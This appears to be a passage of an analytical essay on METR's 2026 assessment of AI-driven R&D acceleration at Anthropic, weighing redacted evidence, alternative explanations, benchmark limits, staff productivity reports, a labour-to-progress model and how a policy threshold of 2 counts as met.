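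METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including intermediate measures of training, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This evidence could help show what caused the gains. If the gains were largest where staff relied most on Claude, that would suggest AI caused them, whereas gains that all followed one new training method would suggest a different cause. Readers cannot make even a rough comparison of this kind because METR gave no breakdown by stage of training. The full evidence might not have settled the question, since METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

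Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason, and it would apply at any AI company, because detailed proof that a company has found a faster way to improve its models would also show competitors how to do the same.

Readers therefore have to trust METR, which has some pressures of its own. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

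### A training method that arrived late

The most specific alternative explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer. On the public version of the index, progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and almost all of that speed-up came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of progress also about doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. The writer asks why large-scale training in reasoning can't explain both speed-ups, since it may have reached Anthropic later.

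This would also help explain the figure of 1.4 for all developers, since METR's comparison period already included OpenAI's faster pace. It fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. METR had seen Anthropic's records of that training and still credited AI with most of the speed-up a year later. That is some evidence of AI's role, but outsiders cannot tell how strong it is.

Part of the increase may also be a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. A company makes such a jump only once for each new size of model, so the lasting acceleration would be less than 1.9 times. Both lines are defensible because the graph has so few models.

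### Tasks with clear answers

The index consists mostly of well-specified tasks with gradable answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such benchmarks are weak evidence about real research. Naam converted index scores into the length of task a model should complete 80% of the time, then compared these lengths with what OpenAI and Google had reported about their internal work. The predicted lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

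A gap of that size is a strong reason not to assume that a model with a high benchmark score can do a researcher's work. It bears less directly on METR's finding, which is about the rate of progress. If the real tasks that models can complete were always 33 times shorter than predicted, their length would still grow at the predicted rate. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, and if that is right, progress on real work has accelerated by less than the index suggests. METR calls the link between its measure and wider ability uncertain, and the benchmarks are becoming less informative as models approach the maximum score.

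### From faster researchers to faster progress

Staff reports would avoid relying on benchmarks, but they tend to overstate the gains, as METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but they estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Anthropic staff had reported becoming four times as productive with Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that AI was as useful as giving every employee four hours for each hour worked, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, and considers it very unlikely. According to Cotra, informal reports by the autumn put the gain from internal models at about twelvefold.

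Cotra's own estimate starts from the other end, and asks how much faster researchers must have become for overall progress to double.

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. In Anthropic's example, each normally improves threefold a year. If the pace doubles, to a factor of 81 a year, while compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of improvement in one. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the speed-up.
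2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from the computing power for their experiments. If the two matter equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 1, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour. Making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. The easy discoveries go first. After some months at the faster pace, each new one takes more work, so Cotra settles on a labour gain of about ten, with wide uncertainty.

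Running the first two steps forwards shows how much of a gain in labour gets lost on the way. If labour grows L-fold and compute stays on its old trend, the overall pace in Anthropic's example is

> (1 + √L) / 2.

| Gain in researchers' labour | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 times | 3 | 2 |
| 12 times | 3.5 | 2.2 |

METR's result would thus require roughly the twelvefold gain that staff report, and Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. If staff were overstating the gain threefold, the true gain would be fourfold and the overall pace only 1.5 times as fast. That is at the bottom of METR's interval, so the measurements cannot exclude it. Sceptics have also been wrong; Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

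The calculation also bears on whether a shortage of computing power will hold research back. With an elasticity of one half and equal weights, extra labour could never double the pace of algorithmic progress, let alone triple it, if the experiments stayed the same. So if AI did cause most of the acceleration by adding labour, the elasticity must be higher than that. Davidson (2026) similarly concludes in *Updates from METR report* that the result rules out the strongest claims about computing bottlenecks. He still thinks that compute could become a limit later, and that some methods may work only at training scales nobody has yet reached. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but METR's analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

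### A threshold of 2 and a measurement of 1.9

In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra compared METR's report with the policy and thought Anthropic had already met it. The published measurement doesn't settle the question, because its central value is just below 2 and its interval extends well to either side. METR also used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which may have been higher. Any measured pace comes with a range, so a threshold defined by an outcome needs a rule for when it counts as met. Without one, a cautious company would act once the upper end of the interval passed 2, but a reluctant one could wait until the lower end did.

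Even so, the outcome half of the threshold drew attention to faster progress that the ability half would have missed. METR found in October that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". By the standard of the February survey, there was still little to report, so anyone watching only for an automated researcher would have had no reason to act while the pace of progress was doubling.

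METR thinks the early warning threshold had plausibly been crossed by 15 July, but its review was not published until sixteen weeks later. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made progress in that time that used to take more than seven months. The delay would have been longer if Anthropic had not given METR access, which its policy allowed it to refuse.

One company's record over one year cannot establish that AI caused the faster progress, since there is no comparable company that did the same research without Claude. It also does not show that faster research had made anything more dangerous by then, as METR still judged the risk from the July models to be low. Scores from the next year or two should help identify the cause. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should level off at about twice the old rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is responsible, the pace should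 keep rising as the models improve, unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly.
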